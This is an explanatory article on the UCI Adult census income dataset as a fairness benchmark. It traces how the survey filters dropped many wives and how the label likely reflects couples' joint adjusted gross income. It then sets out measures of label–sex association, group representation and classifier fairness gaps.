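# How Label–Attribute Association and Uneven Group Sizes in Census Income Data Lead to Unfair Predictions

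## The census income data and the measures of unfairness

Census income datasets are collections of survey records, one per person, that researchers use to build and test programs that predict how much someone earns. The best known is Adult, which Barry Becker, then at Silicon Graphics, extracted from 1994 US census data. He and his colleague Ronny Kohavi donated it in 1996 to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive at the University of California, Irvine, which still offers it for download on its page *Adult* (1996). Because the records include each person's sex, race and income label, Adult has become a standard dataset for studying fairness in machine learning, meaning whether programs fitted to data treat groups of people unequally. High incomes are nearly three times as common among the men in Adult as among the women, and the dataset has about twice as many men as women.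 Each of these properties can, in a different way, lead a program to make predictions that disadvantage women.

### What a row contains

Each row describes one person who answered the March 1994 Current Population Survey, a household survey that the US Census Bureau runs with the Bureau of Labor Statistics, according to the datasheet in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022). The first row in *uci adult income*, a copy of the data hosted on Hugging Face, describes a 39-year-old white man with a bachelor's degree. He has never married, does clerical work for a state government 40 hours a week, has a capital gain of $2,174, and earns $50,000 or less.

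Adult has 48,842 such rows and 14 features, which are columns that a program may use as input. They include sex, race, age, native country, marital status and the person's role in the household (husband, wife, own child and so on). Education appears twice, as a named level and as a number from 1 to 16. Other columns give type of employer, occupation, weekly hours, capital gains and capital losses. The remaining column, fnlwgt, is a survey weight that Census Bureau statisticians use to scale the sample up to the population. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) discard it in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, as several earlier fairness studies did.

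About 7.4% of the rows (3,620) lack a value for employer type, occupation or native country. Many researchers delete these rows and work with the remaining 45,222, so published figures for Adult differ slightly between papers.

A fifteenth column holds the label, the outcome a program must predict. It records only whether the person's income is above $50,000 a year, and people with incomes above that amount have the positive label.

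### From general benchmark to fairness benchmark

Kohavi first used Adult in 1996 to compare the accuracy of general-purpose prediction methods. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues report that the earliest fairness paper they found using Adult was *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009). In that paper, Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy looked for accurate models whose predictions are statistically independent of a given two-valued attribute. Ding and colleagues think they chose Adult partly because it includes sex, race and age. An earlier fairness paper had used a German credit dataset with only 1,000 rows.

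A widely cited 2013 paper by Zemel and colleagues, on recoding data to make predictions fairer, made Adult even more popular, and two major fairness software packages, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, now include it as a standard example. Fabris and colleagues reviewed 558 articles on algorithmic fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 and found that 118 used Adult. The next most common datasets were COMPAS, on criminal reoffending, with 81 uses, and German Credit, with 35. Researchers still use Adult in more recent work. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counts 48 software fairness studies that use it, and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compares methods of reducing bias on separate Adult tasks for sex and race.

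Researchers use Adult partly because influential earlier papers used it. Fabris and colleagues also credit the popular datasets with coming from human processes, recording protected attributes (characteristics such as sex or race on which unequal treatment is suspect), and having an outcome that is more common in some groups than in others. But predicting income has little social use in itself, and they warn against drawing sweeping conclusions from Adult alone. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) treats the task as a stand-in for credit scoring, where a bank would use similar methods on similar columns. The examples below do the same, so a positive prediction represents an approved loan.

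Ding and colleagues also built a modern counterpart, ACSIncome, from the American Community Survey, a larger Census Bureau survey. It keeps the $50,000 threshold for the label and has 1,664,500 records for 2018.

### The four counts

Everything in an audit of Adult by sex goes back to four counts, which anyone can reproduce from the two files that UCI distributes.

| | Above $50,000 | $50,000 or less | Total |
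|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,769 | 14,423 | 16,192 |
| Men | 9,918 | 22,732 | 32,650 |
| Total | 11,687 | 37,155 | 48,842 |

The base rate of a group is the share of its members who have the positive label. For women it is 1,769 / 16,192 = 10.9%, and for men 9,918 / 32,650 = 30.4%, a difference of 19.5 percentage points. Barach (2026) reports the same two rates in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*. The overall rate is 11,687 / 48,842 = 23.93%, which matches the notes UCI distributes with the data.

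*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives different rates, 11.36% for women and 31.25% for men. The difference need not be an error, because these rates fit the smaller copy of Adult that omits incomplete rows, in which the overall rate rises to 24.78%.

### Classifiers, scores and thresholds

A classifier is a rule that takes a person's features and returns a guess at the label. In the textbook *Fairness and machine learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) write $X$ for the features, $Y$ for the true label, $\hat Y$ for the guess and $A$ for the protected attribute. Both $Y$ and $\hat Y$ are 1 for positive and 0 for negative.

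Most classifiers work in two steps. They first compute a score, an estimate of how likely the positive label is for someone with these features:

$$r(x) = P(Y = 1 \mid X = x)$$

They then predict positive when the score $r(x)$ exceeds a decision threshold $t$. Suppose a woman's score is 0.62. If the score is accurate, about 62 in 100 people with her recorded features earn above $50,000. She gets a positive prediction at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. The chapter *Classification* of the same textbook shows that a threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest errors, which makes it the best choice when both kinds of error are equally bad. A lender that loses more on a bad loan than it gains on a good one would set a higher threshold.

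A learning algorithm builds the score from a training set of examples with known labels. The auditor then applies the classifier to separate rows, the test set, and compares its predictions with the labels there. Using separate rows helps detect a classifier that has merely learned quirks of the training rows. Adult comes randomly split into 32,561 training rows and 16,281 test rows. Both parts come from the same survey, so any distortion in how it recorded income would be present in both, and good test results would not show it.

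### Rates within a group

The test rows in each group fall into four cells according to their label and the classifier's prediction. True positives (TP) are people with incomes above $50,000 whom the classifier predicts as positive, and false negatives (FN) are those it predicts as negative. False positives (FP) are people with incomes of $50,000 or less whom it predicts as positive, and true negatives (TN) are the rest.

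This example illustrates the rates with an invented classifier and an invented test set of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, whose base rates are close to those in Adult. For the women, the classifier produces 55 true positives, 55 false negatives, 20 false positives and 870 true negatives. For the men, it produces 195 true positives, 105 false negatives, 70 false positives and 630 true negatives.

| Rate | Formula | Women | Men |
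|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all | 7.5% | 26.5% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 50.0% | 65.0% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 73.3% | 73.6% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 92.5% | 82.5% |

The selection rate is the share of the group that the classifier predicts as positive. The true positive rate is that share among only the people who are above the income threshold, and the false positive rate is that share among those who are not. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct.

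Accuracy is a poor guide to fairness on these data. The invented classifier is ten points more accurate for women, but it misses half of the high-earning women and only about a third of the high-earning men. The pattern is similar in the real data. Ding and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple and common kind of classifier, on Adult and got 85% accuracy overall and 92.7% on women. A rule that predicts "$50,000 or less" for everybody gets most of that accuracy. It is right for 89.1% of the women in Adult and 69.6% of the men, and it does better on women because so few of them earn more than $50,000.

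### Three measures of fairness

Fairness measures compare one or more of these rates across groups. The versions below are for two groups and a two-valued label. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) points out that researchers have developed most fairness definitions and corrections for this setting. Real classifiers almost never have exactly equal rates across groups, so auditors report the size of the gap. Authors differ on the order of subtraction. Here every gap is the men's rate minus the women's, so a positive number means a higher rate for men.

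Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = \text{women}) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = \text{men})$$

When demographic parity fails, the group with the lower selection rate is harmed, because its members get the loan less often whatever they earn. The invented classifier's selection rates differ by 19 points. Many auditors instead use the disparate impact ratio, which divides the disadvantaged group's selection rate by the other group's. Besse and colleagues trace this ratio to the four-fifths rule, which a Californian employment commission introduced in 1971 and which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. The invented classifier's ratio is 7.5 / 26.5, or 0.28.

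Demographic parity does not constrain who gets selected within a group. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The company satisfies demographic parity, but the carelessly chosen hires will perform worse on the job and give their group a bad record.

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates:

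$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 1, A = \text{women}) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 1, A = \text{men})$$

When it fails, the people harmed are those in the group with the lower rate who earn above $50,000 but whom the classifier predicts to earn $50,000 or less. The gap in the example is 15 percentage points.

Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = y, A = \text{women}) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = y, A = \text{men}), \quad y \in \{0, 1\}$$

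Unequal true positive rates harm the same people as before. Unequal false positive rates harm lower earners in the group with the lower rate, who benefit from a mistake less often than lower earners in the other group. If a positive prediction is bad news, as when a model flags likely defaulters, the people harmed are instead those wrongly flagged in the group with the higher rate. Le Quy and colleagues add the absolute gaps in the two rates to get one number between 0 and 2. For the invented classifier, it is 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23.

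Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Both treat the label as a measure of who deserves a positive decision, and critics object that labels often reflect past injustice. Barocas and colleagues agree, but reply that the objection applies to any model trained on such a label. They write that if nobody can agree on an adequate label, the right response may be to stop using the model.

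The rule that predicts "$50,000 or less" for everybody satisfies all three measures, because its selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate are zero in both groups. A fairness figure therefore means little without an accuracy figure. The invented classifier fails all three measures, although its precision is almost the same for women and men. When base rates differ, the measures can conflict.

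### Two properties of the data

The measures so far describe a classifier, but the causes studied here are in the dataset, and an auditor can measure them before any training.

Label–attribute association is statistical dependence between the label and the protected attribute. With two groups it amounts to a difference in base rates:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid A = \text{women}) \neq P(Y = 1 \mid A = \text{men})$$

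The association between label and attribute can exist even if every label is correct. Label bias, in which labels are wrong more often or more harmfully for one group, is a separate defect that cannot be detected from base rates alone.

Group representation is the number of records each group has and its share of the dataset, compared with a stated reference population. Women make up 33.2% of the Adult dataset. Whether that is too few depends on the reference population, and the answer may differ for all adults, everyone in paid work and a particular bank's customers.

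Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023) make the same distinction in *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*. They call an association between group and label "stereotypical bias" and uneven group sizes "representational bias", and they point out that representational bias does not involve the label and can occur in unlabeled data.

Two invented datasets of 200 people show that each property can occur alone. In the one below, the groups are equal in size but the base rates differ.

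| | Above $50,000 | $50,000 or less | Total | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| Men | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |

In the next, men outnumber women four to one, and the base rates are the same.

| | Above $50,000 | $50,000 or less | Total | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 12 | 28 | 40 | 30% |
| Men | 48 | 112 | 160 | 30% |

In the four-to-one dataset, sex does not help a classifier predict income, but the classifier has only 12 high-earning women to learn from. In the dataset with equal-sized groups, sex does help predict income, and both groups have enough records.

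Experiments also support the separation between group size and association, at least in one direction. *Biased Heritage* (2025), a study of photographs labeled by facial expression, deliberately skewed the sizes of demographic groups and found no change in its two measures of association. When it skewed the association instead, group sizes also shifted, though less than in the runs aimed at group size. Someone who edits a dataset to change one property therefore has to check the other afterwards.

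Adult has both properties, and they compound. Only 1,769 of its 48,842 rows, about one in 28, describe a woman above $50,000. If women were half of the rows and kept their base rate, there would be about 2,670 of them. If women kept their third of the rows but had the men's base rate, there would be about 4,920. By this count the difference in base rates accounts for more of the shortage than the difference in numbers, though a count of rows cannot show how much either one matters to a trained model. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) names both as sources of bias against women and concludes that any standard algorithm that optimizes only for accuracy is bound to be unfair to them. To find out which property produces which gap, an auditor can work through these steps:

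1. Trace where the rows and the label came from. A base rate is hard to interpret until it is clear whom the rows cover and which income figure lies behind the label.
2. Measure the association between the label and the protected attribute.
3. Measure how each group is represented, against a named reference population.
4. Train a classifier on the unaltered data, compute the rates by group on the test set, and work out which gaps unequal base rates would produce and which ones uneven group sizes would.
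5. Check that explanation by changing one property of the training set at a time, with the test set left alone.
6. Correct the training data and compute all the rates again, accuracy included.
7. Repeat the audit on other samples, such as ACSIncome, and report the results along with the choices behind them.

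## Tracing where the rows and the income label came from

Women make up 33.2% of Adult and have a base rate of 10.9%, but neither figure necessarily holds for the United States in 1994. Becker and Kohavi chose which survey records to keep and which income figure to turn into the label. A rule that drops more women than men changes the group sizes, and the definition of the label changes the base rates. An audit starts with these choices because they may have created part of the imbalance that an auditor would otherwise attribute to society.

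Census-Income, a related dataset, gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Terran Lane and Kohavi built it from the 1994 and 1995 rounds of the same survey and kept the children and people without jobs whom Adult leaves out. The first row below comes from the counts on OpenML's *Census-Income* page.

| | Women's share of rows | Women above $50,000 | Men above $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census-Income | 52.0% | 2.5% | 10.2% |
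| Adult | 33.2% | 10.9% | 30.4% |

Women make up just over half of the rows in Census-Income but a third in Adult, and the gap in base rates between men and women is 7.6 percentage points in Census-Income and 19.5 in Adult. The comparison is rough because Census-Income covers two survey years and defines income differently.

### The four conditions

According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, Adult includes only records with age above 16, adjusted gross income above $100, survey weight above 1 and hours worked above 0. Becker wanted a set of "reasonably clean records".

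The age condition removes children, who make up about a quarter of Census-Income. Boys and girls are about equally numerous, so removing them has little effect on the balance between the sexes.

The hours condition removes everyone who did no paid work in the preceding year, such as pensioners and full-time homemakers. More women than men were in that position in 1994, so the condition lowers the share of women in the data. The exclusion is a problem for a bank that lends to pensioners but suits a study of wages.

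A record with a survey weight of 1 or less represents almost nobody in the population, and this condition seems to remove few records.

The income condition may have removed far more people in married couples than one would expect from a $100 floor, which appears to exclude only people with practically no income. The floor applies to adjusted gross income, a figure from US tax law that equals income from taxable sources minus certain items, such as retirement contributions and alimony paid.

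### Rebuilding Adult from the survey

For 25 years, anyone who wanted to check these effects lacked the original records. UCI names the source only as the "1994 Census database", which doesn't specify which of the Census Bureau's several data products was used. Ding and colleagues traced it to the March 1994 Current Population Survey through the documentation of Census-Income, which shares a creator with Adult. They downloaded the survey through IPUMS, a University of Minnesota project that redistributes census and survey data.

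The survey has more than 400 variables that could be the sources of Adult's 15 columns, and Adult's notes do not match columns to variables. For each column in turn, Ding and colleagues searched IPUMS by keyword for candidates and wrote a translation from the survey's codes to Adult's. They then looked up every Adult row in the partly rebuilt data and accepted a candidate only if each row had a counterpart that matched it on the new column and all the columns already accepted.

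Thirteen of the 15 columns passed this test. Native country came very close, and the survey weight had no exact match among the weights IPUMS offers, though one had a similar distribution. Without the weight, Ding and colleagues could not apply the fourth condition. They think this is why their version has 49,531 rows, 689 more than Adult.

This match is strong evidence of the source, because a different survey would be very unlikely to agree with Adult on 13 columns for every row. It also gives auditors incomes in dollars, whereas Adult has only a yes-or-no income label.

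### The missing wives

Interviewers collect data on everyone in a household, so the survey includes both spouses when a married couple lives together. Adult should therefore have about as many wives as husbands, apart from couples in which only one spouse had a job. The relationship column in the two UCI files has 19,716 rows marked "Husband" and 2,331 marked "Wife", a ratio of more than eight to one. Husbands make up 60% of the men, and wives make up 14% of the women.

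The hours condition cannot explain a shortage of that size. Well over half of married American women were in the labor force in 1994, so most wives should have met the condition.

The income condition is the more likely cause, because of how the Census Bureau produces adjusted gross income. Interviewers do not ask for it. According to IPUMS CPS, the figure comes from a tax model, a program that simulates each person's tax return from the survey answers and outside statistics. *Methods and Assumptions of the CPS ASEC Tax Model* (Lin, 2022) explains that the current version assumes married couples file jointly, adds up their incomes and attaches the total to the main filer, who is the person listed first in the household.

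If the 1994 model did the same, the other spouse's row would show an adjusted gross income of zero, and that spouse would fail the $100 condition regardless of earnings. Since the survey usually listed the husband first, most of the people removed would be wives. Some wives would remain, because either spouse could be listed first in a jointly owned or rented home, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey, March 1996*, the codebook for the survey two years later.

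This explanation doesn't establish which spouse's row received the total income from a joint return. The Bureau replaced the model in 2004, and Lin's appendix on the older version describes joint returns and summed incomes but doesn't cover this point. The entry for the 1992–2010 variable, IPUMS CPS's *UH_AGI_A1*, covers "all persons" but adds that the "value is from tax filing unit head". That could mean that only the head's row has the amount. It could also mean that both spouses' rows have the head's amount, in which case the wives would have passed the filter.

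The shortage favors the first reading. But none of these tax documents mentions Adult, so the explanation remains an inference, though a good one. An auditor could test it by applying the four conditions to the March 1994 file one at a time and counting the wives who remain after each.

### Whose income the label records

The label may come from the same tax figure. In *Bias in OLAP Queries*, Salimi, Gehrke and Suciu (2018) tested HypDB, a program for finding variables that distort comparisons between groups in a database. On Adult, marital status accounted for most of the difference between women's and men's incomes, ahead of education. They then found that the data contained more married men than married women and that marriage was strongly linked to high income. They concluded that the label is adjusted gross income, that it "could be household income" for couples, and that researchers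 should not use Adult to investigate sex discrimination.

The documentation supports them on the first point. The notes UCI distributes with Adult describe splitting a column called "agrossincome" at 50,000. The Census-Income documentation on OpenML states more explicitly that its label comes from "total person income" and Adult's from "adjusted gross income", and warns that the two may behave differently. Kohavi worked on both datasets.

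The labels of the remaining wives support the second point. In the training file, 745 of the 1,568 wives (47.5%) have the positive label, slightly more than the husbands' 44.9%. The rate among the other women is about 5%. Wives' own earnings could hardly explain this rate. In Census-Income, where the label is based on each person's own income, only 5.5% of the spouses of householders are above $50,000. Many of those spouses had no job, but even if half of them did not work, the rate among the rest would be about 11%. A label based on the couple's combined income would explain why wives and husbands in Adult have nearly the same rate.

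Salimi and colleagues were less accurate on two details. The Bureau simulates the figure rather than taking it from people's tax forms. The figure also covers the people on one tax return, which is narrower than a household because an unmarried partner or a grown child with a job would file separately.

Ding and colleagues seem to contradict Becker and Kohavi by describing $50,000 as a point in the distribution of "individual income". IPUMS does offer a personal measure, INCTOT, which its staff recommend as the nearest thing to gross personal income. But the reconstructed income column had to agree with Adult's label for every row. If Becker and Kohavi split adjusted gross income at $50,000, a personal income variable would be unlikely to match every label. The matching variable is therefore probably adjusted gross income too, which would make "individual income" a loose description. Splitting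 both variables at $50,000 and comparing each with Adult's labels would settle the question.

There is good documentary evidence that the label is adjusted gross income, and the tax model did combine the incomes of married couples. A married person's label in Adult therefore very likely reflects two incomes, though nobody seems to have shown this row by row.

Adult cannot serve as evidence about pay discrimination, because a woman's positive label may be due mostly to her husband's salary, and a man's may depend on the earnings of a wife whom the filter removed. The case against using Adult to compare fairness methods is weaker, because a lender might care about a couple's joint income, and an algorithm can predict that unfairly too. But researchers who use Adult this way should not describe the label as what a person earns.

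The two problems also together affect the quantities an auditor measures. Adult has 17,385 fewer wives than husbands. If half that many wives were missing from the data, and they had positive labels as often as the wives already there, adding them would raise women's share of the rows from 33% to 43% and their base rate from 10.9% to 23.7%. The gap to the men's 30.4% would shrink from 19.5 points to less than 7. This is a rough illustration, and it depends on keeping the joint-income label. If the label were each person's own income, the added wives would have far fewer positive labels, and many husbands would lose theirs.

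ACSIncome, the successor dataset, avoids the problem. Ding and colleagues based both the label and the $100 condition on a survey variable for total personal income, so neither depends on how a couple files its taxes.

### The $50,000 cut-off

The $50,000 cut-off is also a choice. Ding and colleagues put the median income in 1994 at $26,000, so the cut-off was nearly twice the median. They place the cut-off at the 76th percentile of income overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women.

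They describe these as percentiles of the US population, but the figures match the people in Adult, where 23.9% of all rows and 10.9% of women are above $50,000. The percentiles depend on which people are included. In Census-Income, $50,000 is at about the 94th percentile overall and the 97th for women. The percentiles also change over time. In the 2018 ACSIncome data, about 37% of people are above $50,000.

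The high cut-off is also why accuracy is higher for women. Ding and colleagues call this untypical, since models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups.

To find out how much else depends on the cut-off, they used the dollar amounts in their reconstruction to make a series of datasets with cut-offs from $6,000 to about $70,000. They trained a gradient boosted decision tree on each one. This classifier adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before. Accuracy, the gap in selection rates and the gap in true positive rates all changed substantially with the cut-off. They conclude that in many cases the $50,000 cut-off understates the disparities.

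They then applied three corrections at every cut-off, each meant to achieve demographic parity:

- Learning fair representations, the 2013 method of Zemel and colleagues, recodes the data before training.
- A method by Agarwal and colleagues builds the fairness requirement into the training itself.
- The method of Hardt, Price and Srebro leaves the trained classifier alone and adjusts its decisions for each group afterwards.

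Achieving demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy significantly more when the income threshold was near $25,000 than when it was near $50,000. One likely reason is that $25,000 is near the median, so about half of the people earn more than that and a correction has to change many decisions. At $50,000, a classifier can predict that almost nobody in either group earns more and still be right about three-quarters of the time.

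The conflict between fairness measures also changed. When Ding and colleagues enforced demographic parity during training, the gap in true positive rates grew steadily as the income cut-off moved. A researcher who tested only at $50,000 could easily mistake that one result for a general property of the method.

At the highest cut-offs, there were so few positive cases that the margins of error on the true positive rates became very wide, making differences between the corrections hard to tell from chance. Adult's own cut-off is toward the high end of the range, and the problem is worst for the group with the fewest positive labels.

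Ding and colleagues tuned the data-recoding method at $50,000 and kept those settings for the other cut-offs, so it may do worse there partly because it was not retuned. The other two corrections ran on standard settings, so this weakness hardly affects them. A gap or a correction measured on Adult holds for the $50,000 cut-off, and an auditor who wants to say more should repeat the measurement at two or three others.

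### Old categories, blanks and filled-in values

Adult also inherits the survey's categories and its ways of handling missing answers. It records one of five race values for each person and combines Asian people and Pacific Islanders. The American Community Survey codes behind ACSIncome separate those two groups and include a value for people of two or more races. Adult's relationship column has no value for an unmarried partner, although the survey's 1996 codebook does. An audit of Adult by race or family type therefore can't separate groups that these categories combine.

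Some of the blanks stand for known answers. To match the native-country column in every row, Ding and colleagues had to change the survey's codes for Russia and Guyana to "unknown", and they do not know why. Many researchers delete the incomplete rows, which removes all immigrants from those two countries.

The occupation column may also have blanks because income and occupation refer to different times. According to ICPSR's *Current Population Survey* (1995) entry for the March 1994 file, data on employment and income refer to the preceding year, while demographic data refer to the time of the survey. Adult's labels therefore describe incomes in 1993. The 1996 codebook has separate occupation variables for the current job and the longest job of the previous year. If Adult uses the current job, somebody who worked in 1993 but had no job in March 1994 could pass the hours condition and still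 lack an occupation. Deleting incomplete rows would then remove people who had recently lost or left work.

Rows with no missing values can still contain guesses, because when people did not answer an income question, the Census Bureau copied the answer of a similar respondent. This is called hot-deck imputation. In the datasheet for their data, Ding, Hardt and colleagues note that the Bureau imputes some missing values before release. It also top-codes some variables, replacing every amount above a maximum with the maximum, to protect the privacy of people with unusual values. In the 1996 file, the maximum for adjusted gross income is $99,999. This does not affect a label with a $50,000 threshold, but it limits how high the threshold can be set.

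Capital gains need the most care because the values come from the Bureau's old tax model, not from what people reported. Lin writes that the model randomly chose who had gains, using tax statistics for each income class, and set the amounts in relation to adjusted gross income. According to a paper published by the IRS, from 1979 to 2002 the model assigned average amounts from IRS tables. The effect is visible in Census-Income, where 299,285 rows share only 133 different values for capital gains.

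The model then included these gains in adjusted gross income. If Adult's label comes from that figure, as the documentation indicates, the capital gains column was partly derived from the income that a classifier has to predict, and the label includes the simulated gains. A classifier that relies on this column is learning some of the Bureau's calculations, and its accuracy on Adult is weak evidence of how it would perform on gains that people actually reported. An auditor should therefore train the classifier with and without the capital gains and losses columns and compare the gaps.

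## Measuring the association between income and the protected attribute

A classifier trained on Adult learns from the labels, including any effects the income filter and the tax model had on them. An auditor should therefore measure how strongly the labels depend on sex before training a model. The four counts of women and men above and below $50,000 are enough for this.

### Five measures

In the formulas below, $p_m$ and $p_w$ are the base rates for men (30.4%) and women (10.9%), $p$ is the base rate for all rows (23.9%), and $w$ is women's share of the rows (33.2%).

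| Measure | Formula | Adult, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in base rates | $p_m - p_w$ | 19.5 points |
| Ratio of base rates | $p_w / p_m$ | 0.36 |
| Odds ratio | $\frac{p_m/(1-p_m)}{p_w/(1-p_w)}$ | 3.6 |
| Phi coefficient | $(p_m - p_w)\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{p(1-p)}}$ | 0.21 |
| Mutual information | $\sum_{a,y} P(a,y)\,\ln\frac{P(a,y)}{P(a)P(y)}$ | 0.025 |

Without any association, the ratio and the odds ratio would be 1 and the other three measures would be 0.

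The ratio means women have the positive label 36% as often as men. A group's odds are the number of members with the positive label divided by the number without it, or 0.44 for men and 0.12 for women. Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two columns of zeros and ones.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing a person's sex reduces uncertainty about the label, as measured by entropy. Entropy is 0 if everyone has the same label and 0.69 if the two labels are equally common. The entropy of Adult's label is 0.550, and knowing sex reduces it by 0.025, or 4.6%. *FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) normalizes mutual information by dividing it by the smaller of the two columns' entropies. It reports a 95% interval of 0.038 to 0.054 on half of Adult, which includes the 4.6%.

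Which of two datasets shows the stronger association can depend on the measure. In Census-Income, the related dataset that keeps children and people without jobs, the base rates are 2.5% for women and 10.2% for men. The difference is 7.6 points, well under half of Adult's. But the ratio is about 0.25 and the odds ratio is above 4, so the association is stronger than in Adult on those measures. The ratio also depends on which label is counted. In Adult, women have the high-income label 36% as often as men, while men have the label "$50,000 or less" 78% as often as women. The second figure suggests a much smaller gap, although both come from the same four counts. The simplest way to avoid this problem is to publish the two base rates, from which a reader can calculate the difference, the ratio and the odds ratio.

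### Where group size gets in

Phi and mutual information have a different problem, because they depend on how many women there are as well as on how often women have the positive label. Deleting nine out of ten women from Adult at random would change both measures, even though the base rate among women would stay the same, apart from chance.

| Measure | Adult | Nine in ten women deleted |
|---|---|---|
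| Difference in base rates | 19.5 points | 19.5 points |
| Ratio of base rates | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Odds ratio | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Phi coefficient | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Mutual information | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| Normalized mutual information | 0.046 | 0.026 |

The term $w(1-w)$ in the formula for phi is largest when the groups are equal in size and shrinks as one group becomes rare. If nearly every row describes a man, sex can account for little of the variation in income, however little the few women earn. An auditor who tracked only phi would conclude that the association had more than halved, when the dataset had actually lost 14,573 women. Phi and mutual information therefore mix association with group size, which the audit is trying to separate. Mutual information is still useful for an attribute with many categories, since one number covers all of them, but an auditor should not use it to compare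 datasets with different group sizes.

Group size does matter for precision, and a confidence interval is the right place for it. The usual 95% interval for the difference is

$$(p_m - p_w) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{n_m} + \frac{p_w(1-p_w)}{n_w}}$$

where $n_m$ and $n_w$ are the numbers of men and women. For Adult it runs from 18.8 to 20.1 points. With nine in ten women gone, it would run from 17.9 to 21.1. Besse and colleagues calculate an interval of 0.343 to 0.377 for the ratio, and they criticize most work on this measure for giving a bare number with no estimate of its reliability.

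These intervals are probably a little too narrow, because the formula treats every row as an independent draw, but the Current Population Survey interviews whole households. The intervals also account only for sampling error, and an error in the income filter could change the difference by much more.

### The same measures for race

In Tramèr and colleagues' counts for half of Adult, the base rate is 12.2% for Black people, 25.1% for white people, and 27.0% for Asian people and Pacific Islanders. The rate for Black people is 12.9 points lower than the rate for white people (95% interval 11.4 to 14.3), or 0.49 times as high, and the white-to-Black odds ratio is 2.4.

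Phi is 0.09 for these two groups. The difference between them is two-thirds as large as the one between the sexes, but phi is less than half as large, mainly because Black people are only a tenth of the rows in the comparison. If they were a third of the rows, as women are in the comparison by sex, phi would be 0.15.

Besse and colleagues report a milder ratio for race, 0.60, because they compare white people with everyone else. That second group includes Asian people and Pacific Islanders, whose base rate is slightly higher than white people's. Le Quy and colleagues use the same two-way split, which they describe as typical in the field. An auditor who wants to know how Black people fare has to compare them with white people separately.

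### Holding other features fixed

Men and women in Adult also differ in education, working hours and, above all, marital status, so a difference in base rates does not show why their incomes differ. Conditioning on a feature means comparing only men and women who have the same value for that feature. The table conditions on the relationship column of the training file, and its gaps are calculated from unrounded rates.

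| | Men above $50,000 | Women above $50,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands and wives | 44.9% of 13,193 | 47.5% of 1,568 | −2.7 points |
| Everyone else | 8.7% of 8,597 | 4.7% of 9,203 | 3.9 points |
| All | 30.6% of 21,790 | 10.9% of 10,771 | 19.6 points |

Within each of the first two rows, the gap between men's and women's positive-label rates is less than four points. Most of the overall 19.6-point gap arises because three in five men are in the high-rate row, compared with one in seven women. Although the gap in the second row is small in points, men in that row have the positive label nearly twice as often as women.

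To get a single adjusted figure, an auditor averages the gaps, weighting each by the share of all people who have that value $z$ of the feature:

$$\sum_z \left[P(Y=1 \mid \text{men}, z) - P(Y=1 \mid \text{women}, z)\right] P(z)$$

For the table above, this gives 0.9 points.

Salimi and colleagues made this adjustment for several features at once with HypDB, which chooses the features through statistical tests of independence. The adjustment changed the rates from 0.11 to 0.23 for women and from 0.30 to 0.25 for men. The paper prints the raw difference as 0.29, but it should be 0.19. They also estimated a "direct" effect, which excludes any influence of sex through features such as occupation, and found a gap of 0.01.

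HypDB drops every combination of feature values that occurs only among men or only among women, so the adjusted rates describe only the remaining rows. Salimi and colleagues also acknowledge that Adult does not meet the assumptions needed for causal conclusions.

HypDB gave marital status a "responsibility" of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for education and 0.07 for capital gains. The 0.58 is not a share of the income gap, because the income label does not appear in the formula. According to a footnote in the paper, the score equals the mutual information between sex and the feature, divided by the sum of that quantity over all the features considered. Marital status scores highest because it differs most between the men and the women in the data. That is partly because many wives are missing from the data, and the label probably reflects a couple's joint income, so neither the difference in marital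 status between the sexes nor its link with income is good evidence about society in 1994.

### Subgroups with larger gaps

Conditioning can also reveal a gap wider than the overall one. Tramèr and colleagues built FairTest to search for such gaps. It splits the data in half and repeatedly divides the people in the first half by whichever feature gives the strongest average association in the resulting groups, stopping before any group falls below 100 people. It then tests the association in each group on the second half, which it did not use to choose the groups.

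The separate test is necessary because a search through enough subgroups will find some with a large gap by chance. FairTest found 108 candidate subgroups in Adult. At the usual 5% threshold, about five would look significant even if none had a real association, so FairTest applies a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests. Of the 108 subgroups, 57 passed, and FairTest reported only the 10 whose association was stronger than in every larger group containing them.

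| | Women above $50,000 | Men above $50,000 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the test half | 11% | 30% | 19 points | 0.36 |
| Aged 47 or over, education code 9 to 11 | 12% | 44% | 32 points | 0.27 |
| Education code 12 or higher | 24% | 54% | 31 points | 0.44 |

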